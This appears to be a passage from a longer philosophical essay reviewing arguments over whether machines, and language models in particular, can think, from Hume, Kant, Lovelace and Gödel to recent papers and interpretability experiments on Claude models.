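The philosopher Sasha Mudd's essay *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation* (Aeon, 1 October 2026) focuses on reason. It opens with a lecture in which a computer scientist explains that language models optimise and get better at optimising from past experience, and that this is intelligence. Mudd recognised the view from David Hume, who wrote that reason is "the slave of the passions", meaning that it finds ways to get what people want but can't determine what they should want. As the Oxford University Press blog (2015) explains the Humean position, people should change their beliefs when these don't match the world, but they may try to change the world when it doesn't match their desires,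 and no fact makes those desires irrational.

Mudd sides with Immanuel Kant. On her account of him, which Science and Culture Today quotes, reason also lets people question whether a goal deserves to be pursued at all. A person can ask whether she could justify a goal, and whether pursuing it would treat other people as mere tools. Mudd notes that developers judge AI systems by how well they optimise goals supplied from outside, Neely (2026), in *Boards ask how a model performs*, reports. Set out in steps:

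1. A being reasons, in the full sense, only if it can judge ends as well as means.
2. Optimisation finds means to ends that something else has supplied.
3. Machines only optimise.
4. So machines don't reason in the full sense.

Anyone who agrees with Hume will reject premise 1 and hold that humans don't reason about ultimate ends either. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the essay, praises its account of the two philosophers but disagrees with its conclusion. He points out that Hume also believed people have a moral sense, which Mudd leaves out. That moral sense lets even a Humean explain how people come to criticise what they want.

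Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. Developers train a language model by optimisation, but the finished model may do more than optimise. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals reproduce, yet it produced people who take vows of celibacy. Mudd could answer that a model that criticised its own instructions would be applying standards its developers had trained into it. But people also learn their standards from others. On Kant's view, a person can also step back from what she has learned and decide whether to endorse it. The argument needs a reason why no machine could do that.

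Mudd does offer one. She says that prior states push a merely mechanical being forward, whereas a rational being can act for the sake of an imagined future, such as a repaired friendship. Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, rejects this kind of contrast. He argues that free will doesn't require a system's algorithms to be indeterministic or its behaviour to be unpredictable. He asks instead whether the best explanation of the system's behaviour treats it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. A chain of causes also runs through a person's brain when she decides to ring an old friend, yet people still explain the call by her hope of repairing the friendship. Peter Wolfendale, in another essay for Aeon, follows Kant in saying that freedom makes human beings unique, but he thinks we should understand it by analysing it into its component parts.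 If that analysis succeeded, an engineer could try to build the parts.

As a test for thinking, Mudd's requirement also excludes too many beings that plainly think. A two-year-old who drags a chair to the counter to reach the biscuits has worked out how to get them, though she has no view on whether they are worth pursuing. Buckner's lioness would fail the test, and so would probably every other animal. Most adults would pass, because they can question their goals even if they seldom do. But the traveller who concludes that she must miss her flight is thinking, even though she isn't questioning any goal at that moment. Mudd's argument is more convincing as an account of one high form of reason, and as a warning about who gets to choose the ends. She argues that when people equate intelligence with optimisation, that choice passes unnoticed to whoever controls the objective.

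The disagreement between Hume and Kant bears on P2, the premise that a machine that thinks can form aims of its own. If Hume is right, reasoning never produces a basic aim, so a machine could reason very well without wanting anything. If Kant is right, a machine that reasoned in the full sense could set its own aims, but it could also see that some aims are wrong.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She was describing one engine and, as Turing pointed out, did not necessarily mean that no machine could ever think for itself. Later writers turned her remark into a general argument against machine thought.

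1. A machine does only what people know how to order it to do.
2. Thinking requires originating something.
3. So no machine thinks.

Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated hastily. He expected critics to credit the surprise to his own creativity rather than the machine's. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise us wrongly assumes that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. A person can know every rule of chess without knowing whether White can win from a given position, and a programmer can write every line of a program without knowing what it will print.

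He also proposed machines that learn, and said their teachers would often know little about what was going on inside them. Language models fit this description, since nobody wrote the rules they use to choose words. *Do AI agents have minds?* mentions that AI agents have recently solved some of the world's most famous open mathematical questions. Whatever else those agents lack, nobody could have ordered them to write down the answers, because nobody knew them.

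A defender of premise 1 can say that the program, the training data and the instructions still determined everything the machine did. But genes, upbringing and circumstances may determine what people do in the same way. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work was not simply the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Premise 2 is too strong in any case, because the host who stops counting a departing guest in for dinner has drawn an inference that isn't original.

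### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), tried to prove mathematically that the mind is not a computer. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, so a computer can list everything that the system proves. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G for which F proves

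G ↔ F does not prove G

Suppose F proved G. F can check its own proofs, so it would also prove that it proves G. But from G and the line above, it would prove that it *doesn't* prove G, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G. G is true exactly when F doesn't prove it, so if F is consistent, G is true but F cannot prove it.

1. If a mathematician's mind is a computer, some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical truths that she can establish.
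2. If F is consistent, F can't prove its own sentence G.
3. She can establish that G is true.
4. So her mind is not F, and the same goes for any other formal system.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave as early as 1960, challenges premise 3. The reasoning above shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and both the mathematician and F can prove that conditional statement. To prove G itself, she must also establish that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F can't prove its own consistency, so if her mind is F, she can't do it either. Nothing suggests that she can. F would have to describe her entire mathematical ability, and she might not even recognise the description as hers. Experts do misjudge consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing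 that its axioms led to a contradiction.

Lucas answered that people are fundamentally consistent, because they withdraw something when they discover a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent formal system would go on to prove everything. But a programmer can write a program that withdraws claims when it finds a contradiction. And a person's readiness to correct the mistakes she finds doesn't show that no others remain. Turing had already identified the weak point in 1950, when he wrote that mathematicians had proved that every particular machine has limits, but people had merely asserted that the human intellect has none.

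Even if the argument worked, it would show only that no computer could match everything a human mathematician can do, not that computers can't think. Most people think without ever establishing a Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. His argument would not apply to a machine that used the same processes.

A more recent argument, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, starts from everyday life rather than mathematics. Jonathan Simon reconstructs it in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). It begins with systems that no computer can model well, often because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. People manage in a world full of such systems. If their brains were computers, Landgrebe and Smith argue, they could manage only by modelling some of those systems accurately. They conclude that brains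 aren't computers and that people cope by "coupling" with their surroundings, responding continuously as things change. Simon defends the view that human intelligence is computational. The premise about modelling seems too strong. A sailor can't predict the gusts of the next ten minutes, but she can feel each one and lean against it. A yacht's autopilot is a computer, and it also corrects the heading whenever it drifts.

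These arguments would exclude different machines, even if every one of them were sound.

| Argument | What it would bar from thinking | What it would leave possible |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Room | Anything that merely runs a program | A machine with the brain's causal powers |
| Life | Every non-living machine | Artificial life |
| Mudd on reason | Machines that only optimise given ends, and only from reason in the full sense | A machine able to judge ends |
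| Lovelace | Machines that only follow orders people know how to give | Machines that learn |
| Lucas and Penrose | No machine outright, though computers could not match all human mathematics | Computers that think with less mathematical reach |
| Coping | Computers, if thinking requires human-level coping | Machines that couple with their surroundings without computing |

Only Mudd's remark about mechanical beings comes close to ruling out thought in every machine, and if physical causes determine what happens in brains, it rules out thought in people too.

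### The case that a machine could think

The case that machines could think usually starts from *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a mental state is its role in a system, not the material it is made of. For example, seeing drops on the window tends to cause the belief that it is raining, and that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, tends to make a person pick up an umbrella. According to a functionalist, any state that plays this role in full detail is that belief. Putnam, who developed the view in the 1960s, supported it by observing that very different creatures seem to share mental states. An octopus can presumably be in pain, although its nervous system is very different from a human's.

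1. What makes a state a thought is the role it plays among inputs, behaviour and other states.
2. Parts made of different materials can play the same roles.
3. So a machine with the right organisation would think.

Block used his lookup machine to refute the view that any system that gives sensible answers is intelligent. Functionalists also care how a system produces its answers, so they can agree with Block that the machine isn't intelligent.

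Block was nonetheless a critic of functionalism. In 1978 he imagined the people of China linked by radio, each doing the job of one neuron, so that together they controlled an artificial body as a brain would. Functionalism seems to imply that the whole country would then have a mind, and Block found it especially hard to believe that it would feel anything. The case resembles Searle's water pipes, and functionalists give the same answer to both: neurons don't look like ingredients of a mind either, so the oddness of the parts is weak evidence that the whole has no mind.

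Another argument tries to support premise 1 by changing a brain gradually. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn put a version of it to Searle in 1980. Suppose that surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a chip that receives the same signals and sends the same signals on, at the same moments, so the rest of her brain carries on as before. They then replace the other neurons one by one, until all 86 billion or so are chips. Throughout, she talks, plans and solves problems exactly as she would have with her neurons. If she no longer thinks at the end, her thinking stopped either suddenly or gradually. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron among billions ended it. The alternative is that it faded little by little while she went on talking as normal and noticed nothing. The simplest conclusion is that she still thinks, and so a machine made of chips can think.

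Critics object that the argument assumes its conclusion. The chips preserve whatever depends on the pattern of signals, which guarantees that the woman will behave the same and insist that she feels fine. Her insistence is therefore no evidence that anything else has survived. If a cook replaces the sugar in a cake recipe with sweetener, a gram at a time, the cake may taste the same at every stage while its calories fall. Searle thought that a patient's conscious experience might likewise shrink to nothing while her outward behaviour stayed the same.

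The objection is strong against machine consciousness, because a feeling might depend on something besides the pattern of signals, but it is weaker against machine thinking. When the woman with the chips hears of a later flight, she still gives up the conclusion that she must stay the night. Her word "Paris" still has the same links to maps, memories and the city itself. Searle would have to say that she no longer means anything by the word, although she uses it exactly as before. That isn't contradictory, but he would need to explain what meaning requires beyond these links and uses, and he never did.

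Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a whole brain can't be emulated, because no computer can model the brain adequately. If they are right about single neurons too, nobody could make the chips. But each chip only has to respond as its own neuron would, which is a much smaller task than predicting what the entire brain will do next. The replacement also needn't go through exactly the same states as the original brain would have, since bad sleep or a coffee changes those states too, and the person still thinks.

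The gradual replacement keeps the brain's organisation at every step, so it supports at most the claim that a machine organised like a brain could think. Training a language model to predict text does not copy the brain's organisation.

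## Arguments over whether language models think

Language models aren't organised like the brain, so finding out whether they think requires looking at the models themselves. Most arguments start from either the text that models learn from or the way they respond to people.

### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer a short argument about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that applies to language models generally.

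1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models don't think.

The premises don't contradict each other. If thinking would make a model both rational and not rational, then the model doesn't think.

Gottlieb and colleagues, who reject the argument, explain how Stoljar and Zhang support it. A thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or confirm its conclusion. When someone asks ChatGPT where Paris is, Stoljar and Zhang say, the model's evidence concerns only patterns of words, for instance that "France" often follows "Paris is in". Concluding from this that a city lies in a country confuses words with things, like deciding that whales are smaller than mosquitoes because "whale" is the shorter word. If a model thinks, it makes this mistake constantly,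 which gives premise 2. Stoljar and Zhang grant that the model's conclusions, like its evidence, might be only about words, in which case its inferences would be correct.

They support premise 1 by imagining someone who never responds correctly to evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is an extremely irrational one. Ordinary human mistakes don't count against the premise, because people respond correctly often enough.

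Premise 2 is open to doubt because patterns of words can be evidence about the world. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia have never been there. They have read or heard it, which is good evidence because writers usually try to get capitals right. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that human readers know that texts come from people with ways of finding things out. A model would need to have learned something similar, and whether it has depends on what training produces.

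Gottlieb and colleagues dispute premise 1 instead. They argue that an irrational model would make bad inferences, which are still inferences, as the second section explained. Anything that makes inferences thinks, so a model's irrationality would show that it thinks.

This reply doesn't fully answer Stoljar and Zhang. They can accept that a bad inference is still an inference, yet doubt that a system makes any inferences if all its supposed ones are bad. But if we should prefer the interpretation that makes a system most rational, we should interpret a language model as reasoning correctly about words. In 2015 Nigel Richards won the French-language Scrabble world championship without speaking French. He was plainly thinking, but about strings of letters rather than their meanings. The argument from rationality doesn't rule out that a language model thinks in a similarly narrow way.

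### Whether reasons can change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that language models have mental states about the world, and ask how one state leads to the next. They suspect that models make no inferences, not even bad ones, and that if models think, they only associate.

Gottlieb and colleagues test whether reasons can change the transition (see the second section). Two other methods change associations. In *extinction*, a dog that salivates at a bell because food has always followed it stops salivating after hearing the bell many times without food. In *counterconditioning*, the association acquires an opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog to stop leaving the yard. If only these two methods can directly change a transition, the researchers count it as probably associative. They apply the test to four ways of changing what a trained model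 does.

The first is further pre-training. A model trained on nothing but "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which linguists use as an example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence, would always follow "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then trained it on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely appear together, it would start writing "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues call this extinction.

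The next stage is fine-tuning. A model that has learned from internet forums may tell users "that's a stupid question". Human raters give such answers low scores, and training adjusts the weights so that the model stops giving them. This is counterconditioning, with the low score serving as the shock, but the comparison doesn't require the model to feel anything.

Users can also change the sampling settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how adventurous the choice of words is. If the model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is

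pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If "France" scores 5 and "Europe" scores 3, "France" is about 7.4 times as likely as "Europe" at a temperature of 1, but only about 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even in every choice the model makes, whatever the subject. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to putting electrodes in someone's brain, which could disrupt both inferences and associations, so they don't count it as a direct change to any particular transition.

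None of this yet supports the view that models only associate, because repetition and correction also change how people infer. A pupil may give up a faulty method of long division after weeks of having answers marked wrong, but long division is still reasoning. The view is true only if reasons have no effect on models, so testing it depends on the fourth method, conversation.

Gottlieb and colleagues admit that the hardest case is a model that seems to learn a rule from examples in a prompt. If a user writes that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then asks about 4, a model answers 9, as though it had worked out the rule y = 2x + 1. They grant that this looks like learning and not much like association, but they object that a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. They argue that a reason can move a thinker only if the thinker believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if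 it has any, are in its weights. They conclude that what a user types can't become one of the model's beliefs, and so can't be its reason for anything.

They also consider whether a message might work by directing the model's attention, since people can be irrational in what they attend to, as when an employer skips parts of a CV out of prejudice. But on the theory they use, attention is rational or irrational only when an inference controls it, so applying the theory to a model requires already knowing whether the model infers.

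The argument about fixed weights sets too strict a standard for thinking. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation. If he had concluded that he must stay the night and then heard of a later flight, he could have changed his mind before he forgot the news. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, and a model's temporary internal activity, which changes with every message, might contain such judgements. It also doesn't matter that the model would draw its original conclusion again in a fresh chat, because the traveller would do the same if shown the old timetable.

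Suppose the booking agent has reserved a hotel because the last flight leaves too early, and the traveller points out that there is a later one. The agent withdraws its claim about the last flight and books the later one. It may have responded to the reason, or it may give way whenever anyone objects because it has only associated objections with apologies. A better test would be to object to a real error and then, in the same tone, to a correct step, and see whether the agent withdraws only the error. The agent should also act on what follows from the correction, by cancelling the hotel without a reminder. People fail such tests too, so a few failures wouldn't prove much. But if a model passed consistently on unfamiliar subjects, that would be good evidence that it responds to reasons, because the content of the objections would be making the difference.

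Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that conversation at best leaves the evidence unchanged. That conclusion is too weak for their argument, which requires that conversation not work by giving reasons. They describe a possible kind of mind but don't show that language models have it.

The answer affects P2, the premise that a thinking machine can form aims or plans of its own. A machine that only associated one thought with another would still think, but it is hard to see how it could make a plan. A plan involves doing one thing because it leads to another, and none of the machine's thoughts would serve as a reason for another.

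### Beliefs and desires

A more favourable case for models appeared in 2026 in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They begin with whether anything inside a model represents the world, and collect five conditions from rival theories of representation:

- The system's inner states carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
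- Those states affect what the system does, so changing them changes its behaviour.
- The system reasons with them in ways that make sense as ordinary human reasoning.
- The relations among the states mirror the relations among the things they represent, as the distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
- The states arose through a process of selection, such as evolution or, in a model's case, training.

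Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, citing experiments such as one on a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Meeting one condition would show little, since tree rings carry information about a tree's age and nobody thinks that trees have beliefs. Meeting all five shows more because philosophers proposed them as competing accounts of representation. But all these theories explain representation in physical terms, and Goldstein and Levinstein largely set aside the view that it depends on conscious experience, so their argument won't persuade someone who holds that view.

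Representation isn't enough for a mind with desires, since a street map represents a city without wanting anything. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as pursuit of a goal. If the booking agent chose a cheap flight when the traveller wrote "please keep it under 400 euros" and an expensive one when she wrote "my limit is 400 euros", a desire to save her money would explain little about its choices. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive. P2 requires desire, and their case for something like desire is weaker than their case for something like belief.

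Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from observable behavior, such as a user asking ChatGPT for the capital of France and getting the right answer. In their view, ChatGPT understood the question and answered it. They argue that these abilities come with others, because answering questions involves beliefs, goals and intentions.

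Cappelen and Dever describe many of the usual objections as "games of lack", in which a critic names something that minds supposedly need and models don't have, such as a body, a concept of truth or the capacity for pleasure. A defender can deny that minds need it or that models lack it. In a third reply, which they call bootstrapping, the defender infers from what a model does that it has the supposedly missing thing. For example, if we can see that ChatGPT answers questions, and answering questions requires a concept of truth, then ChatGPT has a concept of truth.

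They also warn, much as Millière and Buckner do, against treating bad performance as proof that there is no mind. The warning is fair, but the positive argument depends on the first observation being right. ELIZA's users also thought it had understood them, and a few harder questions would have shown them they were wrong. Modern models handle far harder questions than ELIZA did, so the observation is evidence, but facts about how the models produce their answers could still overturn it.

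### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that ChatGPT has answered anything.

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.
3. So what language models write has no literal meaning.

For premise 1, they imagine a woman called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say Sita has said something false, even though the sentence is true on the other reading. Her intention settles which kind of bat she was talking about. Intentions also matter for words that are less obviously ambiguous, because any string of letters could follow many possible conventions. "There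 is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto but may be about a car in London. The intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that one of them leads her to speak.

They support premise 2 with facts about how models work. Software converts text into numbered tokens before the model receives it, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the baseball bat. The same type of network can also process proteins or the brain activity of a fish, so they argue that nothing indicates to the model that its numbers stand for language. Training also rewards the model only for predicting tokens.

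The point about numbers applies only to the input. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer of the network updates its representation of a token using the surrounding words. By the later layers, "bat" can have quite different representations near "cave" and near "cricket", and these influence what the model writes next. This is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. The network's versatility does not prove much either, since similar neurons in a brain serve both sight and hearing.

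Other philosophers reject premise 1. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who knows nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, her claim is false, because the proof was Gödel's, but she still refers to Peano, because she picked up his name from people who use it for him. They argue that a model picks up names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name's meaning requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so no longer uses it to refer to the emperor.

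They also reject a comparison with photocopiers. A photocopied book keeps the author's meaning because the copier preserves the text, but a model composes new text. To show that meaning has no influence on the model, they imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English but mean entirely different things. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this and say that the second model's words would mean what they mean in that community, just as a child's words would if she grew up there.

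If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, users supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. They call this "ersatz meaning" and agree that people can learn from it. The booking agent's payment command doesn't need even ersatz meaning, because the program executes it whether or not it means anything.

### "It only predicts words"

Many people reach the same sceptical conclusion more quickly, by pointing out that a language model only predicts words. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes this argument carefully, holding that models have no links between words and the physical world and no concept of truth beyond what their training data provides. On this view, when a model explains something, it offers a typical cause for a typical effect. Asked why the grass is wet, it might suggest rain because people who write about wet grass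 often mention rain.

Cappelen and Dever point out that the short version of the argument, that language models predict text and so don't think, is a fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player. A sceptic also has to show that prediction fully explains what the models do, without any appeal to thought.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a sceptic could show this. Two of the four authors work at Google, which makes language models. The sceptic would have to show that explaining an output as word prediction competes with explaining it by beliefs or reasoning, and that the prediction explanation is better.

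Some doubt that explaining a model's output as word prediction rules out explaining it as reasoning. A neuroscientist might explain why a woman reaches for an umbrella by describing how her neurons fire, but she also reaches for it because she thinks it is raining. Predicting words can also be a reasoning task. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to complete an argument. It may do so by reasoning or by recalling a familiar sentence, and we can't tell which just from knowing that it was trained to predict words.

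Explaining a model's output as word prediction is simpler, but that explanation fits any output equally well, so it can't be used to forecast what a model will get right. Suppose a model answers correctly when asked where a character in a story will look for a toy that someone moved while she was out of the room. The model may be able to keep track of what people believe, in which case it should also handle new stories of this kind. Or it may be matching superficial features of familiar stories, in which case small changes should cause errors. Researchers can test these two explanations against each other, but word prediction is compatible with both.

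Grzankowski and colleagues do think the sceptic may be right about consciousness. The training data is full of people describing their experiences, which plausibly explains why a model can write such descriptions without having experiences itself.

They are also cautious about treating mistakes as evidence that models can't think. Models have struggled to count the r's in "strawberry", partly because they receive chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" instead of letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Others failed a changed version of an old riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon treating his son says "that boy is my son", because the surgeon is the boy's mother. When testers changed the dead parent to the mother, models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each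 kind Moses took on the ark, they tend to answer "two", forgetting that it was Noah, and nobody concludes that they can't reason.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend "modest inflationism", the view that we may credit models with beliefs and desires unless there is good evidence against it. They mean beliefs and desires in a thin sense, as internal states with the right content and the right effects on behaviour, and they say we should be much more careful about consciousness. Their starting point, that people naturally talk to models as if they had minds, is weak support, since people did the same with ELIZA. They argue more convincingly that how a model was trained doesn't by itself show that it can't think.

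### The claim of human-level intelligence

In 2026 the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with a machine-learning theorist and a linguist, argued that language models already have human-level intelligence. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost every cognitive task a human can. They don't expect a model to match the best physicists and the best number theorists at once, because no person does. *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, drew 51 responses to their article.

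One commenter repeats Block's objection that a large enough lookup table would satisfy the definition. Defenders of such definitions often reply that behaviour is all we have to go on with other people too. The commenter answers that we also know they are people. A glance is enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that somebody had been filling shops with convincing imitations. We know that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so the same answer is weaker evidence of intelligence from a model than from a person.

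This is a good reason to look beyond behaviour, but it doesn't show that models are imitations. We know what is inside a wax apple, but the dispute here is about what is inside a language model. The commenter also admits that nobody fully understands how human brains produce intelligence either.

Another commenter objects that models have far more data and energy than any person, and compares the contest to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have matched a bird's flight. That affects how much credit the achievement deserves, but a machine that uses more energy to solve a problem has still solved it. Chen and colleagues may be right about "intelligence" in the first section's sense, but that would leave open whether the models *think*.

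### What would count as evidence

Cappelen and Dever would accept ordinary conversation as evidence of thought, and they argue that research into a model's inner mechanisms can't discover its mental states. The commenter with the apples instead wants a reason to believe that the model produces its answers in a way similar enough to ours. Grzankowski and colleagues would lower their confidence if a model kept failing at new versions of a task and nothing like the "strawberry" problem explained the failures. Goldstein and Levinstein would need to see choices that stay consistent enough for a goal to explain them before they were surer about desires.

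For Stoljar and Zhang, the decisive finding would be that a model has evidence about the world as well as about words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the design of language models rules out the right intentions. But an experiment could detect unspoken beliefs and intentions as they define them. They describe an unspoken belief as a set of inner units that correspond to things and vary with them, and an unspoken intention as a connection from such units to behaviour.

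The test that Gottlieb and colleagues propose is almost impossible for a language model to pass. They count training as conditioning, and they say that nothing can become a belief without a change in the weights, so conversation can't supply a reason either. But they accept that looking inside a model could in principle settle the matter. The rule-based theory of inference requires sentence-like representations whose structure drives each step, and they cite studies suggesting that models lack such structure.

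## Experiments on reasoning inside language models

Researchers can read every number that a language model computes, change any of them and run the model again, which nobody can do with a brain. Finding out what the numbers represent is harder, because a single unit in the network usually contributes to many unrelated things.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models. They trained a second network to imitate the model, replacing many of its units with 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. *Circuit tracing* means working out which features strengthen which others on the way to an answer. The resulting diagram describes the imitation, so the researchers treat it as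 a hypothesis about the original model and test it by turning features up or down in that model.

Researchers gave a language model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it added "Austin". A person would probably answer by first identifying Texas, but a model might have memorised a similar sentence. In the researchers' diagram of the model's computation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model wrote "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

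So the model's representation of the state helped determine the answer. The diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time, as someone who grew up in Texas might.

The swap shows that there was a middle step, but so would two associations in a row. "Dallas" might bring up Texas, and "Texas" together with "capital" might bring up Austin. A better test would use a problem whose answer depends on rules introduced in the prompt. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on problems roughly like this: if A or B is true, then C is true; if D is true, then E is true; A is true; is C true? The models had to ignore the irrelevant rule and take several steps without writing any of them down. The researchers identified the circuits that did this.

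The training data doesn't link the letter A to the truth of C, so the model can't answer from a stored association and has to use the rule it has just read. This is closer to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mean by inference, though a circuit for one type of problem is much narrower than a general capacity for logic.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that a language model can plan a rhyme in advance, even though it produces one token at a time. They asked for a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which prepares for a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features,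 the model moved towards "habit" and chose different words leading up to it.

The researchers then inserted a word they had chosen at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases, usually after rewriting the whole line to fit it. For example, inserting "green" after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" produced a line about a meadow.

Here the model chose earlier words to fit how the line would end. This is a small plan, so it is evidence against the claim that models only associate. The user supplied the plan's aim by asking for a rhyme.

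These are selected successes, so they show that such processes occur but not how often. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even for those prompts, it captures only a small part of what the model is doing.

### Words that a model could say

A second line of work looks for a particular kind of content. People can put some of what goes on in their heads into words, such as a plan for dinner, but not the processing that keeps them upright. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division in larger Claude models. They asked which internal states make a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ of the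 network they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the model's list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token in position t, and h_final,t′ is the corresponding list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. J_ℓ measures how a small change at layer ℓ tends to affect the model's output. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts to find states that make the model more likely to say a particular word, whatever the subject. They apply J_ℓ to the model's activity at a given moment and convert the result into a ranked list of words. They call this tool the J-lens, and they call the part of the model's activity that it picks out the J-space.

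The words on the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They repeated the experiment with 50 two-step questions and random replacements. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

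The model used the animal before it had computed the number of legs. Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for another animal changed the answer, and this swap took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. If the animal swap had worked only because the pattern for "spider" contains some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

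The model can also use the same content to answer different questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to match. This matters for the worry about the Dallas example because it suggests that one shared representation informs whatever answer the question requires, as a belief about a country would. But this was one of the more successful cases. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

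A model can do many tasks without this shared store. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when it only had to continue the passage. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active J-space patterns at each token, over a wide band of layers, the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

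This division resembles the one between association and inference. Practised tasks run without the shared store, while tasks that need an intermediate conclusion depend on it. The match isn't exact, since the researchers can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. The lens also finds only concepts with single-token names, and it returns them as an unstructured list. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model represents that spiders have eight legs, which is the kind of structure the rule-based theory of inference is about.

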